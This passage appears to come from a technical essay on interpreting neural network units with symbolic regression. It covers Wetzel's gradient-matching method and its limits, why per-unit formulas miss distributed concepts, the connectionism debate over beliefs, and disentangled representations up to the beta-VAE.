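The gradient search would first find the inner quantity $z=x_1+\tfrac{c}{b}\sin(d\,x_2)$. Ordinary symbolic regression could then find how the output depends on $z$ alone, which is a much easier problem.

### When parallel gradients are not enough

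The chain rule shows that $f=\phi(g)$ implies parallel gradients. The method relies on the converse, that a formula with matching gradients must be the concept up to some $\phi$. Wetzel offers a proof for domains that are compact (closed and bounded) and simply connected (in one piece, with every loop shrinkable to a point). But the proof starts by writing $\nabla f=\phi'(g(\mathbf{x}))\nabla g$, which already assumes the conclusion. Parallel gradients guarantee only that

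$$\nabla f(\mathbf{x})=\lambda(\mathbf{x})\,\nabla g(\mathbf{x})$$

for some factor $\lambda$ that depends on position. Two inputs with the same value of $g$ could have different factors.

A U-shaped domain shows how this can go wrong. Let the base of the U be 3 wide and 1 high, and let two arms, each 1 wide, rise from its ends to a height of 3. Let $g$ be the height $y$, and define

$$f=\begin{cases}y & \text{in the base and the left arm}\\ y+(y-1)^2 & \text{in the right arm}\end{cases}$$

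Where the right arm meets the base, at height 1, both expressions have value 1 and slope 1, so $f$ is smooth there. Its gradient points straight up everywhere, like the gradient of $g$, so the loss is zero. But at height 2, $f$ equals 2 in the left arm and 3 in the right arm, so $f$ is not a function of height alone. The U is compact and simply connected, so the theorem is false as stated.

A level set of $g$ consists of all the inputs at which $g$ has a particular value. Along a smooth path inside a level set, $g$ doesn't change, and neither does $f$, because $f$'s gradient is parallel to $g$'s. So if such a path joins every two inputs with the same value of $g$, then $f$ depends on $g$ alone. The U doesn't meet this condition, because its level set at height 2 consists of two separate segments.

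This is a version of a textbook fact. UC Riverside's *Connectedness and partial differentiation* explains that a function with zero gradient is constant on each connected piece of its domain, but the constants can differ between pieces. A contributor to the online discussion *Grad f is proportional to grad g* gave the correct, weaker version of Wetzel's claim, that each function depends on the other at least locally. Simple connectedness isn't necessary either. A ring has a hole, but if $g$ is the distance from its centre, every level set is a single circle, so the conclusion holds.

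The chain-rule direction has two smaller gaps. The function $\phi(t)=t^3$ is invertible but has zero slope at $t=0$, so the gradient of $f$ is zero there even if the gradient of $g$ isn't. A decreasing $\phi$ reverses the gradient, and the search then finds $-g$ instead of $g$, which is harmless.

Wetzel acknowledges that real data, especially images and categorical data, may violate his assumptions, but he expects the result to hold approximately. Level sets can also split into separate pieces in simple problems. One of his test functions is $x_1^2+\sin(x_2+x_3)$. Where this function exceeds 1, $x_1$ can't be zero, so inputs with positive and negative $x_1$ lie on separate pieces of the same level set. A network could respond more strongly on the positive side, and the search would still return the symmetric formula.

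A quick way to check for this is to plot the unit's activity against the value of the formula that the search found. If the points fall on one curve, the unit's activity depends only on that value, at least for those data. Two branches mean that the formula leaves out something that affects the unit.

### Seven classifiers

Wetzel tested the method on seven artificial problems, using the network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units described earlier. For each problem he drew 10,000 random points, added 1% noise and labelled the points with a known rule. He also ran direct symbolic classification on the same data, searching for a formula that separates the labelled points without using a network.

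| | True rule | Closest match from the gradients | Direct symbolic classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1^2+2x_2^2>1$ | $x_1^2+2x_2^2$ | correct |
| 2 | $x_1^2+3x_1x_2+2x_2^2>5$ | $0.712x_1+x_2$ | failed |
| 3 | $x_1^2+\sin(x_2+x_3)>1$ | $x_1^2+\sin(x_2+x_3)$ | correct |
| 4 | $\exp(x_1-x_2)-\pi x_3>1$ | $\exp(x_1-x_2)-3.125x_3$ | correct |
| 5 | $x_1\exp\big(-\tfrac12(x_2^2+x_3^2)\big)>\tfrac15$ | $x_1\exp\big(-0.479(x_2^2+x_3^2)\big)$ | failed |
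| 6 | $\dfrac{x_1x_2}{(x_3-x_4)^2+(x_5-x_6)^2}>1$ | $x_1x_2-\big((x_3-x_4)^2+(x_5-x_6)^2\big)$ | failed |
| 7 | $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ both above 1, or both below 1 | $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ | $x_1x_2$ |

The formula for experiment 4 is the one Wetzel reached after a further transformation. He counts four of the first six results as exact in form and the other two, experiments 2 and 6, as good approximations.

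In experiment 2 the search returned a linear formula for a quadratic rule. (Wetzel prints a minus sign before $0.712x_1$, but his own expansion of the square requires a plus.) Squaring the formula and rescaling it gives $x_1^2+2.81x_1x_2+1.97x_2^2$, close to the true $x_1^2+3x_1x_2+2x_2^2$. The resemblance depends on the range of the data. Where both variables are positive, the gradient of the true function changes direction by only about 3 degrees, so a formula with a constant gradient fits almost perfectly, with a loss below 0.001. But the true function equals −1 at the point (−3, 2), and a square is never negative, so the squared formula can't match the true function over the whole plane.

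Experiment 6 is harder to judge. Wetzel considers it a failure to find the division, probably because the search settled on the approximation $1/(1+x)\approx1-x$. But when the denominator is positive, the fraction is greater than 1 exactly when the numerator minus the denominator is greater than 0, so the two formulas give every point the same label. Their gradients differ away from the decision boundary, but the labels contain no information about which formula the network should follow. The network may well have learned something closer to the subtraction, in which case the search described it correctly. Plotting the network's activity against each formula would help show which one it learned.

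Wetzel suggests several reasons why the gradient search did better than direct classification in experiments 2, 5 and 6. Every data point gives the gradient search a direction to match, whereas direct classification learns only from points that violate the boundary. The network also smooths out noise before the search begins, and the search doesn't have to use nodes on the threshold. However, the gradient search can't recover the threshold, which direct classification can.

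Both methods output a Pareto front of candidate formulas, and the table lists the ones closest to a known answer. Someone looking for an unknown formula would have to choose without that answer. Wetzel observes that the right formula often sits where the loss drops most steeply along the front. In experiment 5 it didn't, because the front was very flat there.

### Copying a decision and explaining it

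In experiment 7, Wetzel removed every point for which one product was above 1 and the other below it. Among the remaining points, $x_1x_2$ alone predicts the label, and so does $x_3x_4$ alone. Their sum also predicts it, because it is above 2 for one class and below 2 for the other. Direct classification returned $x_1x_2$, while the gradient search returned $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. In a plot, the network's activity followed this sum closely. Its correlation with either product alone was very low.

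The two formulas agree on the kind of data used for training but differ elsewhere. At the point (1.2, 1, 0.5, 1), the products are 1.2 and 0.5. The formula $x_1x_2$ puts this point in the upper class, but the sum of the products, 1.7, puts it in the lower one. Someone who accepted $x_1x_2$ as an explanation of the network would mispredict its behaviour once the two products stopped agreeing.

Wetzel concludes that replicating a network's output is different from interpreting the network. His experiment supports this for yes-or-no decisions, which many different formulas can reproduce. He fitted the symbolic classifier to the labels and never to the network's graded activity, so the experiment doesn't show that copying a network always fails to interpret it. A formula fitted to that activity would probably have needed both products too, since the activity followed their sum.

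The gradient method is itself a strict form of copying, because the formula must increase in the same direction as the unit at thousands of points. This rules out many formulas that only give the same decisions. Like any functional interpretation, the method does not show how the hidden layers compute the formula.

### Twelve invariants from one latent unit

The classifiers' labels came from a formula. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel (2025) tried a harder task, in which the network has to learn a useful quantity on its own. They used Siamese networks, which apply identical copies of one network to different inputs and compare the outputs.

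Each training example has three parts. In one experiment, the anchor is a random matrix $A$, the positive example is $MAM^{-1}$ for some invertible matrix $M$, and the negative example is an unrelated matrix. Training minimizes

$$\max\big(0,\ D_P-D_N+\alpha\big)$$

where $D_P$ is the squared distance between the network's outputs for the anchor and the positive example, $D_N$ is the corresponding distance for the anchor and the negative example, and $\alpha$ is a margin. This pushes the network to give the anchor and the positive example similar outputs and the negative example a different one. A good strategy is to compute an invariant, a quantity that the change from $A$ to $MAM^{-1}$ leaves alone, such as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). For moving particles, the anchor and the positive example come from the same trajectory, so the network can succeed by computing a conserved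 quantity such as energy.

| Experiments | Data | Invariant | Formula found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | matrices of size 2, 3 and 4 | trace | the sum of the diagonal entries, up to scale |
| 2 | 2 × 2 matrices with equal traces | determinant | $A_{12}A_{21}-A_{11}A_{22}$ |
| 4 | 3 × 3 antisymmetric matrices | sum of principal minors | $A_{12}A_{21}+A_{23}A_{32}+A_{13}A_{31}$ |
| 6 | electric and magnetic fields | their inner product | $E_1B_1+E_2B_2+E_3B_3$ |
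| 7–10 | particles in four one-dimensional potentials | energy | for example $v^2+x^2+0.513x^4$ |
| 11 | a particle moving in a plane | angular momentum | $x_2v_1-x_1v_2$ |
| 12 | events in spacetime | spacetime interval | $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2-t^2$ |

All twelve formulas match the known invariants up to scale, sign and small errors in the constants. The determinant and the angular momentum have reversed signs, as they would if $\phi$ were decreasing. The energy in the table is twice the true value of $\tfrac12v^2+\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14x^4$, except that the coefficient of $x^4$ is 0.513 instead of 0.5. These results are more impressive than the classifier results because the network received neither the value of any invariant nor a label computed by thresholding one.

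Knowing the answers still helped Patel and Wetzel in several places. They picked the candidate on each Pareto front that most closely matched the correct expression. In some experiments the network had learned only a polynomial approximation, and they fixed this by sampling inputs from a wider range. For the energy of one system, another candidate on the front used $\exp(x^2)$, which matches $1+x^2+\tfrac12x^4$ up to the $x^4$ term. A researcher studying an unknown system might not know which candidate to trust or realize that the input range was too narrow.

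The trace and the determinant are both invariants of a 2 × 2 matrix, and the network learned the trace. To get it to learn the determinant instead, Patel and Wetzel gave all three matrices in each example the same trace, so the trace could not distinguish them. They suggest repeating this, holding each discovered invariant fixed until the network learns another.

The interpreted layer had only one unit, like the output layer of Wetzel's classifiers, so the network couldn't encode the trace and the determinant as mixtures across two units. Wetzel says the method suits any unit in any layer, but all 19 experiments applied it to the only unit of a one-unit layer, so none tested it on a distributed code.

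### Formulas fitted to outputs alone

Researchers can also ignore the units and fit a formula to a system's answers. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The researchers asked the model to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit and count the ones in strings of six binary digits. A program extracted the number from each written answer, and PySR searched for a formula that linked that number to the numbers in the question.

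For addition, multiplication and temperature, the correct formula appeared on the Pareto front. But the program's selection rule, which looks for the largest drop in error per added node, chose a more complicated one each time. For multiplication it chose

$$x_1\left(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

Tan and colleagues conclude that the model mostly gets these tasks right, with some systematic errors. The multiplication formula is weak evidence that the errors are systematic. Its extra term is tiny for most numbers but becomes very large when $\sin x_0$ is close to 0.053, as it is for a handful of three-digit numbers, including 132 and 223. It is hard to imagine a multiplication procedure that would go wrong this way. The search may have found a flexible expression that happened to reduce the error on a few wrong answers.

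For counting, no correct formula appeared on the front. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be linked to theorems showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't in general count exactly in inputs of arbitrary length when their numerical precision is limited. But the strings in this test had six digits, so there were only 64, and the theorems don't rule out a model getting all 64 right.

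Even a perfect fit would reveal little about how the model computes the sum, because a model that had memorised every sum and one that added digit by digit and carried would both yield $x_0+x_1$.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used fitted formulas to test whether a network had discovered a law of physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of planetary positions. The transformer's predictions of the next position explained more than 99.99% of the variance. The simulations followed Newton's laws, in which the force between a planet and its star is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

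The network had never produced a force, so the researchers trained it further to predict the size of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems of one planet and one star. They then ran PySR on its predictions for new systems. They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, each standing for a different galaxy, and obtained five different formulas, including

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

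Three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance. The control predictions came from looking up the two training cases with the most similar masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered the correct law from these predictions in all five samples, so neither the sample size nor the search program caused the nonsensical formulas.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. That wording can mislead, because all the predictions came from one trained network, which computes one fixed function. If that function had followed a short law in $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$, all five searches should have found it or something close to it. It didn't, so PySR returned whichever short expression happened to fit each sample best. The disagreement is good evidence that the predictions follow no simple force law, but the five formulas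 aren't laws the network uses, so there would be no point in studying any one of them.

The researchers ran a smaller test on three language models that were current in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 times and the force at ten of those times. It had to predict the remaining forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the fitted formulas again differed from Newton's law.

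A network can predict orbits without calculating forces. Kepler described orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them, and a network could likewise fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside transformers for both forces and the parameters of ellipses. They first examined a network trained by Vafa and colleagues, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of numbers. These lists started out random, so those for neighbouring bins were initially unrelated. After training, a linear readout of the lists explained only 86% of the variance in position. Calculating a force from such imprecise positions would be difficult, although the network might also have stored positions in a nonlinear form.

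Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on simpler data, with coordinates as ordinary numbers and noise added to the past positions. They varied how many past positions the network could see and tested linear readouts in every layer. The table shows the approximate share of variance that the best readouts explained.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
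|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

In these simulations, two successive positions are enough to work out both the force and the ellipse. The differences therefore reflect how directly each network represents them. The networks that saw more positions predicted orbits more accurately but represented force less precisely.

Like the failed force laws, a formula fitted to force predictions can be nonsense even if the network contains an orderly description of the orbit, because the researchers looked for the wrong concept. Nobody has shown that this was true of the original network, where Liu and colleagues tested only the map of positions. They also had to guess in advance which quantities to look for. They point out that symbolic regression might one day automate this, but it would have to search in the right place. Each of their readouts was a weighted sum over many activations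 in a layer, so a network could represent an ellipse almost perfectly even if no single unit's formula describes one.

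## Why formulas for units can miss a distributed concept

A better search program would not close this gap. Suppose PySR returned a perfect formula for every unit in a layer. If the network spreads a concept over that layer, none of those formulas would be a formula for the concept. The argument has two premises:

1. The method takes one unit and returns one formula $T$, whose value is a single number. The formula matches the unit's activity up to an invertible function, so $a_j=\phi(T)$.
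2. Some readout recovers the concept $c$ from the whole population, but no single unit's activity is an invertible function of $c$.

Suppose that a unit's formula also matched the concept, so that $T=\psi(c)$ for some invertible $\psi$. The unit's activity would then be $\phi(\psi(c))$, an invertible function of $c$, which contradicts premise 2. Wetzel accepts this conclusion for his own framework, writing that it "cannot capture information distributed among multiple neurons".

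Premise 2 fails for copied codes, where every unit carries the concept, but holds for the other four kinds of code. A unit can lose part of the concept, as a cosine-tuned unit does when it has the same activity at two angles, or its activity can also depend on things other than the concept. Looking at the whole population is safer. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* points out that each layer of a feedforward network fully determines all later layers, so anything a later layer computes is a function of the earlier layer's activity vector.

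A complete list of exact formulas still contains the information about the concept, because the exact activities of all the units determine it. But the list leaves out the readout that combines those activities. The gradient method also discards each unit's $\phi$, which the readout may need.

### Two concepts in two units

Let the concepts be $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$, and let two units carry their sum and their difference:

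$$h_1=x_1x_2+x_3,\qquad h_2=x_1x_2-x_3$$

This is a version of the rotated code, so a linear readout recovers both concepts exactly: $(h_1+h_2)/2=x_1x_2$ and $(h_1-h_2)/2=x_3$.

The table compares four candidate formulas with $h_1$ at the input (1, 2, 3), using the loss from the gradient method.

| Candidate | Gradient | At (1, 2, 3) | Angle to the gradient of $h_1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
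| $x_1x_2$ | $(x_2,\,x_1,\,0)$ | (2, 1, 0) | 24° | 0.17 |
| $x_3$ | $(0,\,0,\,1)$ | (0, 0, 1) | 66° | 1.18 |
| $x_1x_2-x_3$ | $(x_2,\,x_1,\,-1)$ | (2, 1, −1) | 48° | 0.67 |
| $x_1x_2+x_3$ | $(x_2,\,x_1,\,1)$ | (2, 1, 1) | 0° | 0 |

The gradient of $h_1$ is never parallel to that of $x_1x_2$, because the third component is always 1 for $h_1$ and always 0 for $x_1x_2$. It is parallel to the gradient of $x_3$ only where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both zero. The same holds for $h_2$, apart from a sign. A successful search therefore rejects both concepts and returns their sum for one unit and their difference for the other. Each formula has five nodes and matches its unit exactly, but neither isolates a concept.

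A unit's formula doesn't show whether a sum is a concept or a mixture of concepts, because that depends on how the later layers use it. Someone who spots $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$ as terms in these formulas and guesses that they are the concepts could therefore be wrong. In a different network, the units could carry $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$ while the later layers use only their sum and their difference. The sum and the difference would then be the network's concepts, even though the unit formulas would look like ideal ones. In Wetzel's seventh experiment, a sum of two products was the concept, because the network's only output followed it.

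### The cost of more mixing

Real units may mix far more than two concepts. Consider a unit that computes a sum of $k$ terms of the form $c(x_ix_j)$, each with its own constant. One term takes five nodes (a constant, two variables and two multiplication signs), and joining the terms takes $k-1$ plus signs. The total is

$$5k+(k-1)=6k-1$$

Wetzel limited his formulas to 30 nodes, which is enough for five terms (29 nodes) but not six (35). The gradient search ignores overall scale, so it can drop one constant and one multiplication sign, but six terms would still need 33 nodes. Terms that share a variable can take fewer nodes, since $x_1x_2+x_1x_3$ can be written as $x_1(x_2+x_3)$.

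A five-term formula can describe a unit well when a few concepts dominate it, but it loses more when the unit mixes its concepts more evenly. Suppose a unit combines 50 independent products that all vary by the same amount. If the unit weights them equally, any five of them account for 10% of the variance in its activity. If each weight is half the one before, the five largest terms account for 99.9%.

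Users can raise the node limit, but this makes the search much harder. With the four arithmetic operations, ten variables and a constant, there are 42,592 trees of the size needed for a single term $c(x_ix_j)$ and about $3\times10^{30}$ of the size needed for a five-term sum. Many of these trees are equivalent, and an evolutionary search examines only a tiny fraction. Tan and colleagues note that the search space also grows combinatorially with the number of input variables. Searching for each of the five products separately would be far easier, but an investigator would have to separate the products first.

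A faster computer can make the search easier, and Patel and Wetzel compare gradients to avoid the distortion between a concept and a unit. Neither helps with a mismatch of dimensions. A unit's activity is one number, while a layer may hold several concepts, or one concept, such as an angle, that needs two coordinates. The sum-and-difference example has no distortion and needs very little search, so its difficulty comes entirely from this mismatch.

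### From one unit to several

Bau Lab recommends studying the vector space of all the units together instead of treating each unit as a separate number. The chain rule extends the gradient test to that setting. This extension, derived below, is not a result from either of Wetzel's papers.

Let $f=(f_1,\dots,f_m)$ be the activities of $m$ units and $g=(g_1,\dots,g_m)$ the values of $m$ concepts, with $f=\Phi(g)$ for an invertible $\Phi$ whose matrix of slopes is also invertible. Then

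$$\nabla f_i(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial\Phi_i}{\partial g_k}\big(g(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\nabla g_k(\mathbf{x})$$

Each unit's gradient is a weighted sum of the concepts' gradients. Because the matrix of slopes is invertible, each concept's gradient is also a weighted sum of the units' gradients. The two sets of gradients therefore span the same space at every input:

$$\operatorname{span}\{\nabla f_1,\dots,\nabla f_m\}=\operatorname{span}\{\nabla g_1,\dots,\nabla g_m\}$$

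With one unit and one concept, each span is a line, so the condition requires only that the two gradients be parallel. In the example, the unit gradients at (1, 2, 3) are (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −1). Their sum is (4, 2, 0), twice the gradient of $x_1x_2$, and their difference is (0, 0, 2), twice the gradient of $x_3$.

This suggests a way to search for one concept at a time. Let $P(\mathbf{x})$ be the matrix that projects any vector onto the span of the unit gradients, and give each candidate formula $T$ the loss

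$$L(T)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\|\nabla T(\mathbf{x}_i)-P(\mathbf{x}_i)\nabla T(\mathbf{x}_i)\|^2}{\|\nabla T(\mathbf{x}_i)\|^2}$$

The loss is 0 if the candidate's gradient always lies in the span and 1 if it is always at right angles to it. Both $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$ have a loss of 0. The candidate $x_1$ has a loss of 0.2 at (1, 2, 3), so the search can reject it.

But any function of the concepts also passes the test, including $x_1x_2+x_3$ and the product $x_1x_2x_3$. With a single unit, the test leaves open only how the concept's scale is stretched, but with several units it accepts every invertible recombination of the concepts. A search that prefers short formulas would return $x_3$ and $x_1x_2$, which is correct here because the concepts have shorter formulas than their mixtures. The search would wrongly return the same two formulas for the imagined network whose later layers use the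 sum and the difference.

The test also cannot exclude any formula when the layer is wide. If a third unit carries $x_1$, the three unit gradients are linearly independent at almost every input, so they span the three-dimensional input space and every formula has a loss of 0. Wetzel's classifiers had two to six inputs and 1,000 units in each hidden layer, more than enough for the gradients to span the input space. The test can exclude formulas only if the layer has fewer independent gradients than the network has inputs.

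Superposition causes the opposite error. If the inputs are three features stored in two units, along directions 120 degrees apart, each feature has a loss of 1/3. The test therefore rejects all three, even though a readout with a threshold recovers any one of them perfectly when the others are off. The gradients also reflect what would happen if other features switched on, which is rare in sparse data.

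### Ways around the argument

An investigator can also apply the method to a weighted sum of units because, like a single unit, it has one value for each input, and its gradient is the same weighted sum of the unit gradients. If a linear readout recovers a concept, the investigator can treat the readout's direction as a new unit and search for its formula. In the example, weighting both units equally gives exactly $x_1x_2$. The argument therefore rules out formulas for the network's own units, but not for well-chosen directions.

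Choosing the direction is difficult because fitting a readout requires the value of the concept for many inputs. Patel and Wetzel object that comparing a network only with concepts researchers already know can't lead to new discoveries. This objection is weaker when someone has measured a quantity but has no formula for it, since the measurements are enough to fit a readout.

Without measurements, one could try many directions and keep those with the shortest formulas. The table shows this search for the two-unit example. A direction at angle $\alpha$ computes $h_1\cos\alpha+h_2\sin\alpha$, and the formulas omit overall scale and sign.

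| Angle | Formula | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (the unit $h_1$) | $x_1x_2+x_3$ | 5 |
| 30° | $x_1x_2+0.268\,x_3$ | 7 |
| 45° | $x_1x_2$ | 3 |
| 90° (the unit $h_2$) | $x_1x_2-x_3$ | 5 |
| 135° | $x_3$ | 1 |

The two concepts stand out clearly. With steps of one degree, the scan takes 180 searches for two units but about $10^{20}$ for ten, so larger layers need another way to propose directions. The scan again assumes that the network uses the shortest formulas.

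Another option is to keep the unit formulas and compare them. Suppose one unit computes $3x_1^2+6x_2^2+x_3$ and another computes $x_1^2+2x_2^2-4x_3$. The coefficients of the squares are in the ratio 1 to 2 in both, while the coefficient of $x_3$ varies independently. This is a good clue that the network represents $x_1^2+2x_2^2$ as one quantity, and each further unit with the same ratio strengthens it.

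The comparison works only if the concept's terms survive in the unit formulas. Tan and colleagues warn that a network may spread one function over several components in an entangled, piecewise way, so that each component holds a fragment. A layer of six units can approximate $x_1^2+x_2^2$ like this, for inputs between 0 and 3. Three of the units compute

$$\max(0,\,x_1),\qquad \max(0,\,x_1-1),\qquad \max(0,\,x_1-2)$$

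and the other three do the same for $x_2$. If the next layer gives each set the weights 1, 2 and 2, the total is never more than 0.5 away from $x_1^2+x_2^2$, which ranges from 0 to 18. All six unit formulas are short and exact. None contains a square or involves both inputs, so comparing them would reveal no common term.

Terms shared between units' formulas can also mislead, because they may have no effect on the output. *Parameter symmetries determine representational geometry in overparameterized nonlinear networks* examines weight changes that preserve a network's function exactly but alter its internal activity, and describes the resulting activity as task-related features plus noise from these symmetries. If one unit carries $x_1x_2+r$, another carries $r$, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first, then $r$ appears in both formulas but cancels out.

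Some concepts may have no short formula in any coordinates, so rotating the units would not produce one. It is hard to imagine such a formula for whether a photograph contains a dog. Failing to find a formula for a unit is therefore weak evidence that the network distributes the concept. For components whose overall behaviour is too complex for one expression, SLIME, a method from Tan and colleagues, fits a simple formula to the component's behaviour near one chosen input. The formula can be accurate near that input but wrong elsewhere.

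There is also evidence that units are better building blocks than this argument suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that, in language model layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, the units form as sparse a basis as the directions learned by sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders are networks that rewrite activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. About 100 units were enough to control the models' behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. In a task that went from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of units encoded individual steps, such as finding the state.

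This result weakens the case for abandoning units, but not the argument that a formula for each unit can miss a distributed concept. In the two-unit example, the circuit that computes $x_1x_2$ contains only those two units, and neither unit's formula is $x_1x_2$. Knowing which hundred units matter narrows the search considerably, but researchers still have to work out how to combine them.

### An older argument about beliefs

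Philosophers debated a similar problem decades before these methods existed. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon asked whether a neural network could have beliefs in the everyday sense. Everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate items. On this view, a person can gain one belief without changing the rest, and can act on one belief while another that would have justified the same action plays no part. The three philosophers called this assumption propositional modularity.

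Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true or false. The network used the same weights for all 16 judgments. They then trained a second network on those propositions plus one more. Its weights differed throughout from the first network's, and they could find no part of it that held the extra proposition. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people do not have beliefs as everyday psychology describes them.

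In *What Is the "D" in "PDP"?* (1991; PDP stands for parallel distributed processing), Tim van Gelder argued that the essence of distribution is superposition, meaning that a network uses the same resources to represent many items at once. This sense of superposition is broader than the one in recent work on neural networks, because it doesn't require more features than units.

Two weights are enough to show what he meant. Suppose a network with two inputs and one output should answer $p$ to the input (1, 1) and $q$ to the input (1, −1). The weights that achieve this are

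$$w_1=\frac{p+q}{2},\qquad w_2=\frac{p-q}{2}$$

With $p=3$ and $q=1$, the weights are 2 and 1. Changing $q$ to 5 makes them 4 and −1. Both weights change although only one stored answer did, so someone comparing the networks weight by weight would not find either answer in a weight of its own. Yet $w_1+w_2$ is always $p$ and $w_1-w_2$ is always $q$. The two-unit example used the same sum and difference, but with activities instead of weights.

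Several replies to Ramsey, Stich and Garon rely on this difference between individual parts and the whole. Andy Clark, in *Connectionist Minds* (1990), argued that they had chosen too low a level of description. He pointed to cluster analysis, which groups inputs by the similarity of the hidden activity they produce. In NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, the groups matched categories such as vowels and consonants, even though individual weights made no sense. Paul Smolensky's *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology* (1995) argued for treating beliefs as properties of all the weights taken together. In the two-weight network, "stores the answer 3 for (1, 1)" is such a property, and it holds exactly when the weights sum to 3.

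Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel addressed causation in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994). They took the original argument to assume that if the weights encoding one item are active, every other item encoded in the same weights must be active too, and they rejected this assumption with a counterexample. The two-weight network also illustrates their point. Its answer to (1, 1) is $p$ whatever the value of $q$, so only one stored item affects the answer even though both weights take part.

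The separation is this clean only because the two input patterns are at right angles. For the input (1, 0), the answer is $(p+q)/2$, which depends on both items. A network with overlapping inputs and a nonlinear hidden layer, like the one Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained, may not separate its propositions as cleanly. The replies show that a network can have separate beliefs even when they share weights, which blocks the general argument, but each network still has to be examined individually.

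Recent experiments have found separable structure in trained networks. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* studies recurrent networks and transformers trained to predict the next item in sequences where the right answer depended on a number the input never stated directly. It uses causal tests, among other methods, to interpret the networks' raw activity as algorithms that update distinct variables. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses Smolensky's 1990 formalism, in which vectors explicitly encode a symbolic structure. A single equation in this formalism could replace a network's entire process for generating its representations, with little or no change in the network's behaviour.

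Both results are evidence that a distributed code can contain discrete parts. But they concern activity, which changes with every input. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already rejected the idea that beliefs could be patterns of activity, because people keep most of their beliefs while thinking about something else.

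## Disentangled representations and when they can be learned

The sum-and-difference example would have been easy to interpret if the network had represented $x_1x_2$ in one unit and $x_3$ in the other. A network that represents each concept in its own unit has a disentangled representation, and symbolic regression can be applied to its units one at a time. Researchers have tried to train such networks, mostly without labels for the concepts.

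### What counts as disentangled

Suppose the data come from underlying factors $g_1,\dots,g_m$, such as the position, size and colour of an object in an image. A representation is disentangled if each unit depends on at most one of them:

$$h_j=\phi_j\big(g_{k(j)}\big)$$

Here $k(j)$ is the factor that unit $j$ follows. A stricter definition also allows only one unit per factor, which rules out codes with duplicate units. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) reports that no formal definition is widely accepted.

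Modularity usually means the weaker condition, in which several units may depend on the same factor. Statistical independence concerns how units vary together over the data, not what each one depends on. For example, the units of a rotated code can be independent even though each one mixes two factors. A sparse code can also mix factors. If two factors have ten values each, a layer could use 100 units, one for every combination. Only 1% of the units would be on at a time, yet every unit would depend on both factors.

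Tall people tend to be heavier, so a unit for height and a unit for weight are correlated, but the representation is still disentangled. A training method that requires uncorrelated units would entangle the two factors. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the method could keep height, $g_1$, and replace weight, $g_2$, with $g_2-0.5g_1$. Correlation also complicates measurement, since a pure height unit carries some information about weight. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, therefore measure the information a unit carries about one factor once the others are known.

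Whether a unit counts as disentangled also depends on which factors are listed. A unit that encodes body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) is entangled if the factors are height and weight, but disentangled if they are height and body mass index.

Position in a plane has no natural pair of axes. Units for east–west and north–south position are no better than units for the two diagonals, though each pair is entangled relative to the other. One remedy is to treat position as a single two-dimensional factor and let a group of units encode it together, provided they respond to nothing else. Even then, a formula for one unit in the group describes only part of the position.

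### The beta-VAE

An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The units of the narrow layer are its latent units. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder computes a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ for each latent unit, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve they define. Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, added an adjustable weight $\beta$ to the training loss:

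$$L=\text{reconstruction error}+\beta\cdot\frac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\big)$$

The second term measures how far each bell curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. A unit that has those values for every input adds no penalty and carries no information. A unit with mean 1 and spread 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.3 nats, or about 3.3 bits. An ordinary VAE has $\beta=1$. Raising $\beta$ increases the penalty on information, so the network transmits only what improves the reconstruction most, and its reconstructions usually get worse.

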